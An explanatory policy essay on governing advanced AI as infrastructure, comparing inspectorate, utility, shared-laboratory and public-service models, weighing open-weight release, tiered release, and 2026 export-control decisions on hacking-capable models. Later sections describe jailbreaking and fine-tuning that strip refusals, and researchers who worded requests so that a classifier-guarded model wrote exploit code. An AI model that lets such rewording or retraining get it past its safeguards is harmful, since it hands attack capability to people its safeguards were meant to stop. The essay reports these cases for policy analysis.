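# Governing advanced AI as infrastructure: the institutions proposed beyond open-source release

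## What it means to treat AI as infrastructure

Infrastructure means the equipment and services on which a society depends, such as roads, water mains, the power grid and telephone lines. Governments rarely leave these to ordinary market rules. They inspect some, set prices for others and own many outright. Since about 2023, a group including lawyers, security researchers, former world leaders and founders of AI firms has argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needs comparable institutions. Their proposals include an international inspectorate, a treaty, a joint laboratory, utility regulation, public computing centres and state ownership. Others think developers should publish their models openly, so that no single company or government controls the technology. People who call AI infrastructure mean different things by the word, which obscures many of their disagreements.

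### Training, weights and access

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train a language model, the developer starts with random weights, feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict the next fragment of a word, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a vast number of repetitions the model predicts text well, and further training on human ratings and practice tasks enables it to answer questions or write software. The developer then fixes the weights and runs the model for users, a step called inference.

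Both steps use compute, or computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawmakers like this figure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. They can use it to set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law's rules apply. A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover this model, but it would cover one with twice the weights and twice the data. Such laws usually target frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached.

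Once training ends, most of what the developer paid for is in a file of weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing restrictions the developer trained into it. A company that wants to sell access without letting customers copy the model keeps the weights on its own servers and accepts requests through an application programming interface (API). It can then log what people ask, refuse some requests, raise the price or close an account. If the developer instead lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight. Downloaders need their own or rented chips, but the developer can no longer monitor what they do or withdraw the model. Supporters of openness value this independence from the supplier. An open-weight model counts as open-source only if the developer also publishes the code and enough information about the data for others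 to study, change and rebuild it.

### The AI stack

*Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by the American law professors Sitaraman and Narechania, divides the industry into four layers, together known as the AI stack: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. It gives the example of a person typing a question into ChatGPT in 2023. ChatGPT, the application, passed the question to a model, GPT-4. The model ran on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, which used chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made.

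Few companies worked at the lower layers. According to Sitaraman and Narechania, a single Dutch firm, ASML, then supplied the machines for printing the smallest chips, at 150 to 200 million dollars per machine. Only TSMC and Samsung manufactured such chips, Nvidia held between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for the graphics processors used in AI, and three companies dominated cloud computing. Those figures are now out of date, but the concern about companies that operate at two layers at once is more lasting. Microsoft rented out cloud computing and also had a financial stake in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, so it had a reason to favour OpenAI over rivals that also came to it for computing power. A small firm that builds an application on someone else's model is in a similar position to those rivals, since its supplier may sell a competing application.

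### Four senses of infrastructure

Arguments for treating AI as infrastructure start from dependence on it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) points to AI's broad effects on society, its place in the routine work of officials and professionals, and a reliance that is hard to undo once a public agency has built its procedures around a vendor's system. The United States has a more formal test. According to a summary by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency considers whether the assets form a coherent sector, whether disruption would be debilitating for security, the economy or public health, whether existing rules leave sector-wide risks unmanaged, and whether coordination would be worthwhile. In August 2026, ARI (2026) called on the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. Attackers could take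 AI services offline or, worse, corrupt them while they appear to work well, and no company can defend against that alone. Facilities are also vulnerable to physical attack, and Jabbour (2026), an official of the World Economic Forum, cited Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data-centre facilities in March 2026 in arguing for compute as a national utility.

The kind of designation ARI wants would help protect AI companies from attackers, but it would not settle who may build a frontier model, who should own it, or on what terms the owner must sell access. Dependence on AI is not enough to answer those questions, so people who propose institutions also claim that AI resembles a particular older kind of infrastructure.

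Some people compare AI to a hazardous facility, such as a nuclear plant, and want an inspectorate to oversee it. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under a system known as safeguards, IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material so that states do not divert it to weapons. For AI, chips would take the place of uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that several make this substitution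 because chips are tangible and come from few suppliers. The analogy is limited, according to the same literature, because chips emit no radiation for a detector to pick up and nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to releasing a finished model's weights for anyone to copy.

Sitaraman and Narechania worry instead about bottlenecks. Parts of the AI industry share the traits of railways and electricity suppliers: other businesses need the service as an input, building it costs a great deal, and large suppliers have an advantage over small ones. The traditional answer is to regulate such suppliers as utilities. A nondiscrimination rule requires a supplier to serve all comparable customers, including its rivals, on the same terms. Structural separation bans one company from owning businesses at two layers of the industry. These rules address inflated prices and refusals to deal, which can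 ruin a competitor even if no model behaves dangerously.

A third view is that AI is a scientific instrument too expensive for most who need it. The institutional model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where states pool money for shared machines. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, lists several such plans. In one, Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence calls for a "CERN for AI" whose collaborators would freely share data and knowledge. In another, the open-source network LAION asks for an international facility with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips.

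Still others regard AI as a basic public service, like schooling. A public option is a service that government provides alongside private ones and opens to all who qualify; Sitaraman and Narechania give libraries, swimming pools and parcel post as American examples. It puts pressure on private prices and reaches people whom the market passes over. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *AI as Infrastructure*, a glossary entry, has roughly this sense in view and stresses the need for public investment. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) goes further and sketches "public AI utilities" that would budget and ration the running of models much as a grid operator balances electricity. (The vocabulary is treacherous at this point, since a utility in the American legal tradition is often a private company with public duties.)

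Four officials could look at the same large data centre, all be right about it, and each draft a different law. A nuclear-style inspector would count the chips and ask what training run they are being used for. A utility commissioner would ask for the price list and check whether the owner's subsidiary pays the same as its rivals. The head of a research council would ask for computing time. A minister of education would ask whether schools can afford the service and, if they can't, what it would cost the state to provide its own.

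*AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, argues that comparing a future AI body to the IAEA, CERN or the World Trade Organization brings in unspoken assumptions about which problems need global governance and whether a new organisation is feasible. The survey also cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher policing, while people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures. Most of the second group still favoured policing, though by a smaller majority, which suggests that an analogy can influence a judgement without deciding it.

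The historical parallel is also looser than it looks. The proposed institution depends largely on which feature of the precedent the proposer picks out, so the precedent's name is a poor guide to it. Hatz traces calls for an IAEA, a CERN and a Manhattan Project for AI to the same nuclear past. Calls for an IAEA draw on the danger of the material, calls for a CERN on the shared laboratory, and calls for a Manhattan Project on the government's drive to build the bomb. The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) likewise explains publicly provided AI both as "a BBC or PBS for AI" and as "a CERN or DARPA for AI" (DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency), although a public broadcaster and a research agency have little in common beyond the funding.

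Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear technology even where the analogy fails, because governments can still learn what to avoid from a failed 1940s plan. That seems right, though it supports studying the old institutions more than copying them.

### Classifying the institutions

One remedy is to identify the work that needs doing before choosing institutions to do it. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023) warns that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. It recommends asking first which benefits and risks need international management, then which functions those require, and then which organisations could perform them. The paper behind this advice, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), lists eight functions, from safety research to the control of inputs such as chips, and groups them into four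 institutions. Several of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such institutions would oversee or have to bargain with.

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what researchers know about opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. The commission would have much less research to draw on. The IPCC's most recent assessment at the time drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while Ho and colleagues found relatively little existing research on the risks of advanced AI. They also feared that governments would politicise the results.

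The proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help national regulators apply them and possibly monitor compliance. However, international standard-setting tends to be slow, and according to the proposal, models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced models and distribute them to societies that the market serves badly. One precedent is Gavi, a partnership that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poorer countries. AI is a harder case than vaccines because a general-purpose model that helps a hospital may also help someone design a weapon, and many of the intended recipients lack the training and infrastructure to make much use of it.

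Lastly, an AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the compute, engineers and model access to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. It would follow the example of CERN and the fusion experiment ITER. Companies might well refuse to give access to their models, because a visiting researcher could copy the weights. The project could also draw safety specialists away from the companies that build frontier models.

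This scheme covers three of the four senses of infrastructure. The Governance Organization suits the hazardous facility, the Safety Project suits the shared instrument, and the Collaborative roughly suits the public service, but nothing in the scheme suits the bottleneck. Ho and colleagues mention the prices private firms charge only as one reason for the Collaborative, presumably because they were looking for international functions and governments have mostly regulated utilities domestically.

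The Institute for Law & AI covers a wider range, with seven models and 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Enforcement bodies are especially common among them.

| Function | Existing bodies | What a version for AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | IPCC | Publish assessments and keep a database of incidents |
| Political consensus and norms | OECD, G7, G20 | Host talks and draft non-binding standards |
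| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Certify countries, with trade barriers against the uncertified |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | Inspect data centres and approve large training runs |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Warn governments of a dangerous system and coordinate their response |
| Joint research | CERN, ITER | Pool compute for safety research, or hold a monopoly on the most advanced work |
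| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Supply models to countries that lack them |

Besides creating new institutions, states can regulate at home and count on the effects abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or adapt the organisations they already have. The Institute for Law & AI concedes that recent trends in world politics often push states towards the last two options. The Carnegie Endowment expected several overlapping institutions to emerge, with no single body in charge.

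### Five questions for every proposal

Plans this different are hard to compare on their own terms, but anyone can put the same five questions to each of them.

*What is controlled?* It may be chips, training runs, weights, prices or the ownership of companies. The choice can become outdated. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from methods that need fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold will let through increasingly capable models.

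A national regulator, a club of allied states, a United Nations body and a company's shareholders would each use the same power over AI differently. Clubs decide faster but may have more trouble enlisting other countries later.

Knowing who owns a model or controls its weights isn't enough to tell who gets access to it. An institution can keep strict control of the weights while offering generous access through an API, and a publicly owned model may still be closed to foreigners.

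Verification means checking that a state or company keeps an agreement, without relying on its word. Self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, is the least demanding option for governments but doesn't meet that standard. Outside reviewers can examine a country's regulations, as they do in civil aviation, and inspectors inside data centres would go further. Ho and colleagues expected consensus to be harder to reach the more intrusive the monitoring. Domestic rules also differ in how much monitoring they need. Sitaraman and Narechania prefer structural separation partly because a regulator can easily see whether a company owns a forbidden business, whereas equal-treatment rules need constant monitoring.

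A major power may refuse to join an international AI institution. In 1946 the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Ho and colleagues suggest inducements to join, such as reserving access to advanced AI for participants, or restricting AI imports from uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from places without aviation certification. Such measures might persuade a middle-sized country, but they have much less influence on a state that can make its own chips and train its own frontier models. A government can impose a utility rule on companies within its reach without other countries' agreement, but the rule doesn't affect a laboratory in a country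 that has declined to adopt one.

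## Releasing model weights openly, and what that leaves unsolved

A developer can publish a model's weights just by uploading a file, whereas an international inspectorate needs states to join it and a utility rule needs a legislature to pass it. No foreign government can block open release by refusing to take part, which is one reason many people prefer it to new institutions. Once thousands of people hold copies, no single owner can decide who uses the model or what they pay for it.

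### The case for open weights

Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that 25 companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models unduly. They included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, the main host of open models. Cybersecurity Dive also lists Google and OpenAI, although both sell access to closed models. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, compares AI to open-source software, which large technology firms and the US military now rely on. It credits that software with lowering costs and, more importantly, with giving engineers a shared body of knowledge and control over their own tools.

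Control matters because a company that rents a model through an API can lose access to it. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor in November. SpaceX had bought Cursor's parent company, and OpenAI could not be sure that the new owner would keep to the contract, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). If Cursor had been running downloaded weights, OpenAI could not have taken them away. A government that rents a foreign model runs the same risk, and the supplier's own government could also order the supplier to cut off access.

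Countries without a frontier developer have the most to gain from open release. Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty*, a November 2025 open letter to the French president, the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission, argues that Europe has to build its digital sovereignty because it cannot buy it. The copy on the Open Source Initiative's site adds that local communities could adapt open models to their own languages and that outsiders could audit them. However, most models described as open are only open-weight, so auditors can test them and study their internals but cannot check the training data.

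The argument about prices is that any firm with enough chips can offer the same open model, so hosts compete on the cost of running it, and customers who dislike every host can run it themselves. In January 2025, R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rivalled OpenAI's o1. A newsletter in *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by the research organisation Epoch AI, put R1's cost at a thirtieth of o1's.

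There is little evidence of wider economic benefits. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, found few studies of open-weight models and had to infer their value from older research on open software and open science. One such study projects that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent of national output in the long run. That figure may be a fair guide to the value of open-weight models, although large AI models run on far fewer computers than free software does.

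Nvidia, the campaign's leading company, also has a commercial interest in it. Jolyen points out in *Jensen Huang’s Resignation Raises Questions Over Nvidia’s Open AI Strategy* that everyone who runs an open model is a potential buyer of Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia needs such buyers because Google and OpenAI are developing their own processors.

### How far behind open models are, and who publishes them

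Independence is worth less if the model you can keep is far worse than the one you can only rent. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag is the number of days between the two dates.

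ECI scores are uncertain, so the researchers repeatedly resampled the test results and recalculated every score. They treated the older leader as "not significantly better", and the open model as having caught up, if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. That standard is generous, and the average lag grew to six months when they required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leader's. The gap averaged 8 index points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11, which is roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

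| Model | Publisher | Release | ECI | Training compute (FLOP, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, China | April 2026 | 151.6 | no estimate |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, China | February 2026 | 146.6 | no estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | 140.8 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
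| GPT-5 (closed) | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | OpenAI, United States | April 2026 | 158.2 | no estimate |

These figures come from Epoch AI's data, and the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. When Kimi K2.6 was released, it scored higher than GPT-5, which was eight months old, but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out the previous November and scored 153.5.

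The true gap between open and closed models is probably wider than public tests show. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the people who run them often reach open models through outside hosts, which may run the models badly. Even a doubled lag would be well under a year and a half, which is tolerable for many uses. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that two newer Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that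 had made closed models profitable.

Most publishers of the strongest open models are now Chinese. American companies still release some, including Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron family. But Meta, for years the best-known American publisher of open weights, made its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, available only through an API, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as API-only, although earlier Qwen models were open. Özcan and colleagues had already suggested that the Chinese government might restrict releases to protect its strategic interests.

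This weakens the argument that open weights make countries independent. The GLM-5.3 weights can't be taken back, but nobody outside Z.ai has a right to the next model. If the publishers stopped releasing weights, a country that relied on them would keep the models it had, but those would fall further behind the most advanced ones. One argument for publicly funded open models is that they would make the supply less dependent on a few companies' plans.

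### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights openly, so any dangerous ability discovered later stays available. Users can also get past the model's refusals of harmful requests, either by finding wording that avoids them (jailbreaking) or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning is cheap, and according to Özcan and colleagues, users sometimes weaken a model's protections by accident while adapting it for something harmless. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military work although the licence forbade it.

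Some open models are released with weak safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI used for comparison.

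According to AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI*, signatories of the July letter supporting open weights accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that closed models are not safe either, because attackers can hack or abuse them in ways that are hard to detect, and that a market with a few large closed suppliers makes each failure more serious. In Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, a group of companies argued the same month that determined attackers will get powerful AI anyway, so defenders need models they can test and modify themselves. The group wants openness to be accompanied by rigorous evaluation, rules against malicious use and fast repairs.

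The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes how models from OpenAI, a closed developer, broke into Hugging Face that summer. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that systems which stop one such attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. Papadatos gave the example of a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

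Later evidence partly supports Papadatos. Developers of open-source software such as the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can read the fix and work out the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A closed model may be just as capable of this, but its developer can watch for the attempt and close the account.

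The lag between closed and open models is the time defenders have to prepare. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks, whereas earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model with comparable ability within months, and keeping the original models closed will have given defenders time to repair software.

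The advocates' argument is strongest for this kind of threat, where the same model that finds a flaw can help to fix it. It is much weaker for biology, because even a fast vaccine against a new pathogen takes months. Özcan and colleagues report that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models had occurred by July 2025, but warn that nobody was systematically tracking when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. That record is therefore only modest reassurance about stronger models.

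### Chips, clouds and the "false promise"

Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), who divided the industry into four layers, raise a different objection in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers at Stanford University, and groups including GitHub and Hugging Face, had argued that open models would spread power and let small firms compete. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a false promise and give four reasons.

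First, models called "open" vary in how open they are, and some licences stop users from challenging the model's owner. This objection is weaker than it was. Epoch AI classifies Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek's recent models as free of restrictions on use, but Google's Gemma 4 as restricted.

Their second and third reasons concern chips and cloud computing, the lower layers of the stack. Releasing a model openly does not reduce concentration in those layers, and a firm that builds on an open model still has to rent machines from companies that sell their own models. Those companies can favour their own products, bundle them with other services or build them into popular applications. In 2019 Amazon launched a cloud database that drew on MongoDB, an open-source rival, and Narechania and Sitaraman argue that Amazon appropriated the work of MongoDB's developers. They also cite Linux, which never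 seriously threatened Windows on personal computers, and the Firefox browser, whose innovations its larger competitors absorbed.

Finally, a dominant company can use openness to stay dominant. Google published the Android operating system, outside developers wrote applications for it, and the market for phone operating systems became a duopoly of Google and Apple. Meta gave away PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, and can now easily adopt what academics build with it.

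Advocates can answer that nobody has to train a large model to benefit from one. In its September announcement of the Hugging Face deal, Nvidia argued that open models let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced capabilities without training each model from scratch. Running them is also getting easier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. Training may need less hardware than the leaders' budgets imply, too. On Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about a tenth of the compute, five months later. (A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore miss Kimi K2.5. It would also narrowly miss DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10²⁴.)

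Narechania and Sitaraman also thought that open models might quickly fall behind closed ones that big companies tie into their other products. That hasn't happened with capability. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months in early 2026. Linux is also an awkward example for them to choose, because a product can fail with consumers and still become infrastructure, and the signatories of the July letter point to the success of open-source software inside large organisations.

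The argument about chips is stronger. A government that downloads Kimi K3 still needs data centres, and chips to run them, to serve it to millions of citizens. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who negotiates on its semiconductor plans, said in November 2026 that Europe had no alternative to Nvidia, according to Știrile ProTV's *Europa nu are alternative la Nvidia*. Competition authorities have worried about Nvidia for years. Kirkwood's *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (2025) describes inquiries in the United States, Britain, the European Union, France, South Korea and China. American officials asked whether Nvidia penalised buyers who also used other companies' chips, and Nvidia acknowledged allocating chips to the customers it thought would use them soonest. Open weights don't protect buyers from a supplier's control over who gets chips, which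 is why Narechania and Sitaraman would regulate the lower layers directly, with utility rules and structural separation.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

The dependence extends to the site where people find open models. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for 12.93 billion dollars. Over 18 million people use the site, which holds more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. The sale would move the main distribution point for open models from an independent private company to the leading seller of the chips that run them.

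Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO says Hugging Face will remain an open platform* recalls that Hugging Face had turned down an investment from Nvidia months earlier, and that its executives had told the *Financial Times* that its strength in open models came from being neutral. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder, support competing chips and clouds, and not require anyone to use Nvidia hardware. His promise amounts to a voluntary nondiscrimination rule, with no regulator to enforce it.

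Nvidia could keep all those promises and still skew the market in its favour. Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face* summarises an argument by Tobias Mann of *The Register* that the company might document its own chips better, make new models work on them first, show them more prominently or subsidise computing time. The developers of llama.cpp, a project for running models on one's own machine, had also joined Hugging Face, so Nvidia would gain influence over software that people use to avoid the cloud.

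Nvidia argues that misusing Hugging Face would be against its own interests. Justin Boitano, one of its vice-presidents, told reporters that developers will come to the site only if they trust it and can run their models wherever they want, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. Open weights also offer some protection. Under an unrestricted licence, anyone may copy a model to another site, so an owner who abused the platform could not cut off access to the files. Moving 18 million users, with their habits, reviews and working integrations, would be much harder. Competition from a new host would therefore limit flagrant abuse but do little to prevent subtle steering.

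Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, which carries a Reuters report, describes Justice Department officials asking whether Nvidia would capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such questions are routine in merger reviews and may not lead to any action. Huang resigned on 12 November. Delangue promised that Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI, but Jolyen found that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, had not publicly set out her position on the company's open-model investments. Nvidia's next leader can revise Huang's pledge.

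### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose keeping most models open while withholding the dangerous ones. Testers would first assess what a model can do in specific threat scenarios, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or attack a power grid. Government AI safety institutes would lead in setting risk thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry, and perhaps from security agencies that hold classified information. The proposal draws on the British institute's "safety case", which consists of a precise claim about what is safe about a system, test results, and an argument that the results support the claim. The outcome would determine how widely the developer may share the model.

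| Degree of openness | Evidence or condition | Who gets what |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Credible assessment finds the risk low | Anyone can download and alter the weights |
| Verified access | The model exceeds a risk threshold but offers clear scientific benefit | Vetted researchers can download it under security rules |
| Sandbox | Research is useful, but handing over weights is too risky | Users can experiment while the weights stay with the host |
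| No release | No credible case that release would be safe | Nobody outside gets access |

The UK Biobank already works somewhat like the second tier, letting approved scientists use sensitive health data if they meet its security standards. Engineers are trying to make protections that survive fine-tuning, or to erase dangerous knowledge from a model before release. If they succeed, the tiers could change, and developers could release stronger models openly. These methods are at an early stage, and nobody knows whether erased knowledge stays erased after retraining.

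OpenAI has tried something like the first step on its own. In 2025 it said it would test an open-weight model against its internal safety framework before publishing it. It delayed the release in July on safety grounds, then published gpt-oss-120b in August. No outside body set the standard or checked the result, and the tiered scheme is vague about both. The scheme has no numerical thresholds and no precise test for choosing between verified access and a sandbox. Safety institutes would write the standards, governments would enforce them and developers would run the access programmes, but the proposal names no one to settle a dispute over a particular model. The institutes also have different priorities. Britain's focuses on frontier risks and Singapore's on particular applications, while the future of the American institute was uncertain in 2025.

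An advocate of open release would object that the lower tiers give up what made openness valuable. A researcher in a sandbox can lose access as easily as an API customer, and vetting tends to favour people at well-known institutions. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without them. Such a restriction seems acceptable for a model that could help an amateur cause an epidemic, but hard to justify for one that is merely better at programming, so the institutes' choice of which models to restrict matters a great deal.

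It also depends on China. In 2025 Anthropic said its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Less than a week after Opus 4 came out, DeepSeek published an updated version of its open-weight R1, which Özcan and colleagues describe as more capable than Opus 4 on combined tests. Epoch AI's index puts R1 slightly lower, at 142.2 against 143.4, but the two were close on both measures. These scores measure general capability, and R1 may have been less useful to a weapon-maker than Opus 4. Still, a developer outside the scheme can publish a model that members would have kept in a sandbox, and users in member countries can download it too.

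## How access to the strongest models was decided in 2026

Under tiered release, someone has to decide which users can be trusted with a dangerous model. In 2026 this issue arose for several closed models that were unusually good at hacking. Anthropic made the first decision by drawing up a list of users. The US Secretary of Commerce then overruled the company three days after it released a new model.

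### Anthropic's list

On 7 April Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, and wanted the people who maintain important software to find the flaws before attackers did.

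Eleven launch partners got access, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. So did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. UN Today's figure of around 40 seems to leave out the launch partners. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) justifies the choice on the grounds that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours companies with a worldwide market. The hospital system of a country of five million people could never reach 100 million, however badly it needed the help. Anthropic thought that hundreds of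 thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools.

UN Today objects that a private company made these choices without a government mandate or international oversight. Anthropic had expressed a partly similar view in April, when it suggested that an independent public-private body might eventually take over the work. The US government intervened instead, ten days after the June expansion.

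### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released its next model on 9 June in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

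The government learned of Amazon's report, and on the afternoon of Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Unless Anthropic obtained a licence, the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

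Lutnick relied on export law, which the United States has long used to keep sensitive technology from rival states. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in his letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it notify a single company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that certain exports need a licence because military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia might obtain the item.

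The department had to stretch both grounds to justify the order. Its earlier rules covered the export of weights, which API customers never receive. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely, with no transfer of code or technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence is also limited to particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered all foreigners. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing a risk. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order overturned.

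Anthropic disputed the size of the risk. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later reported that all eight other models it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could easily get elsewhere.

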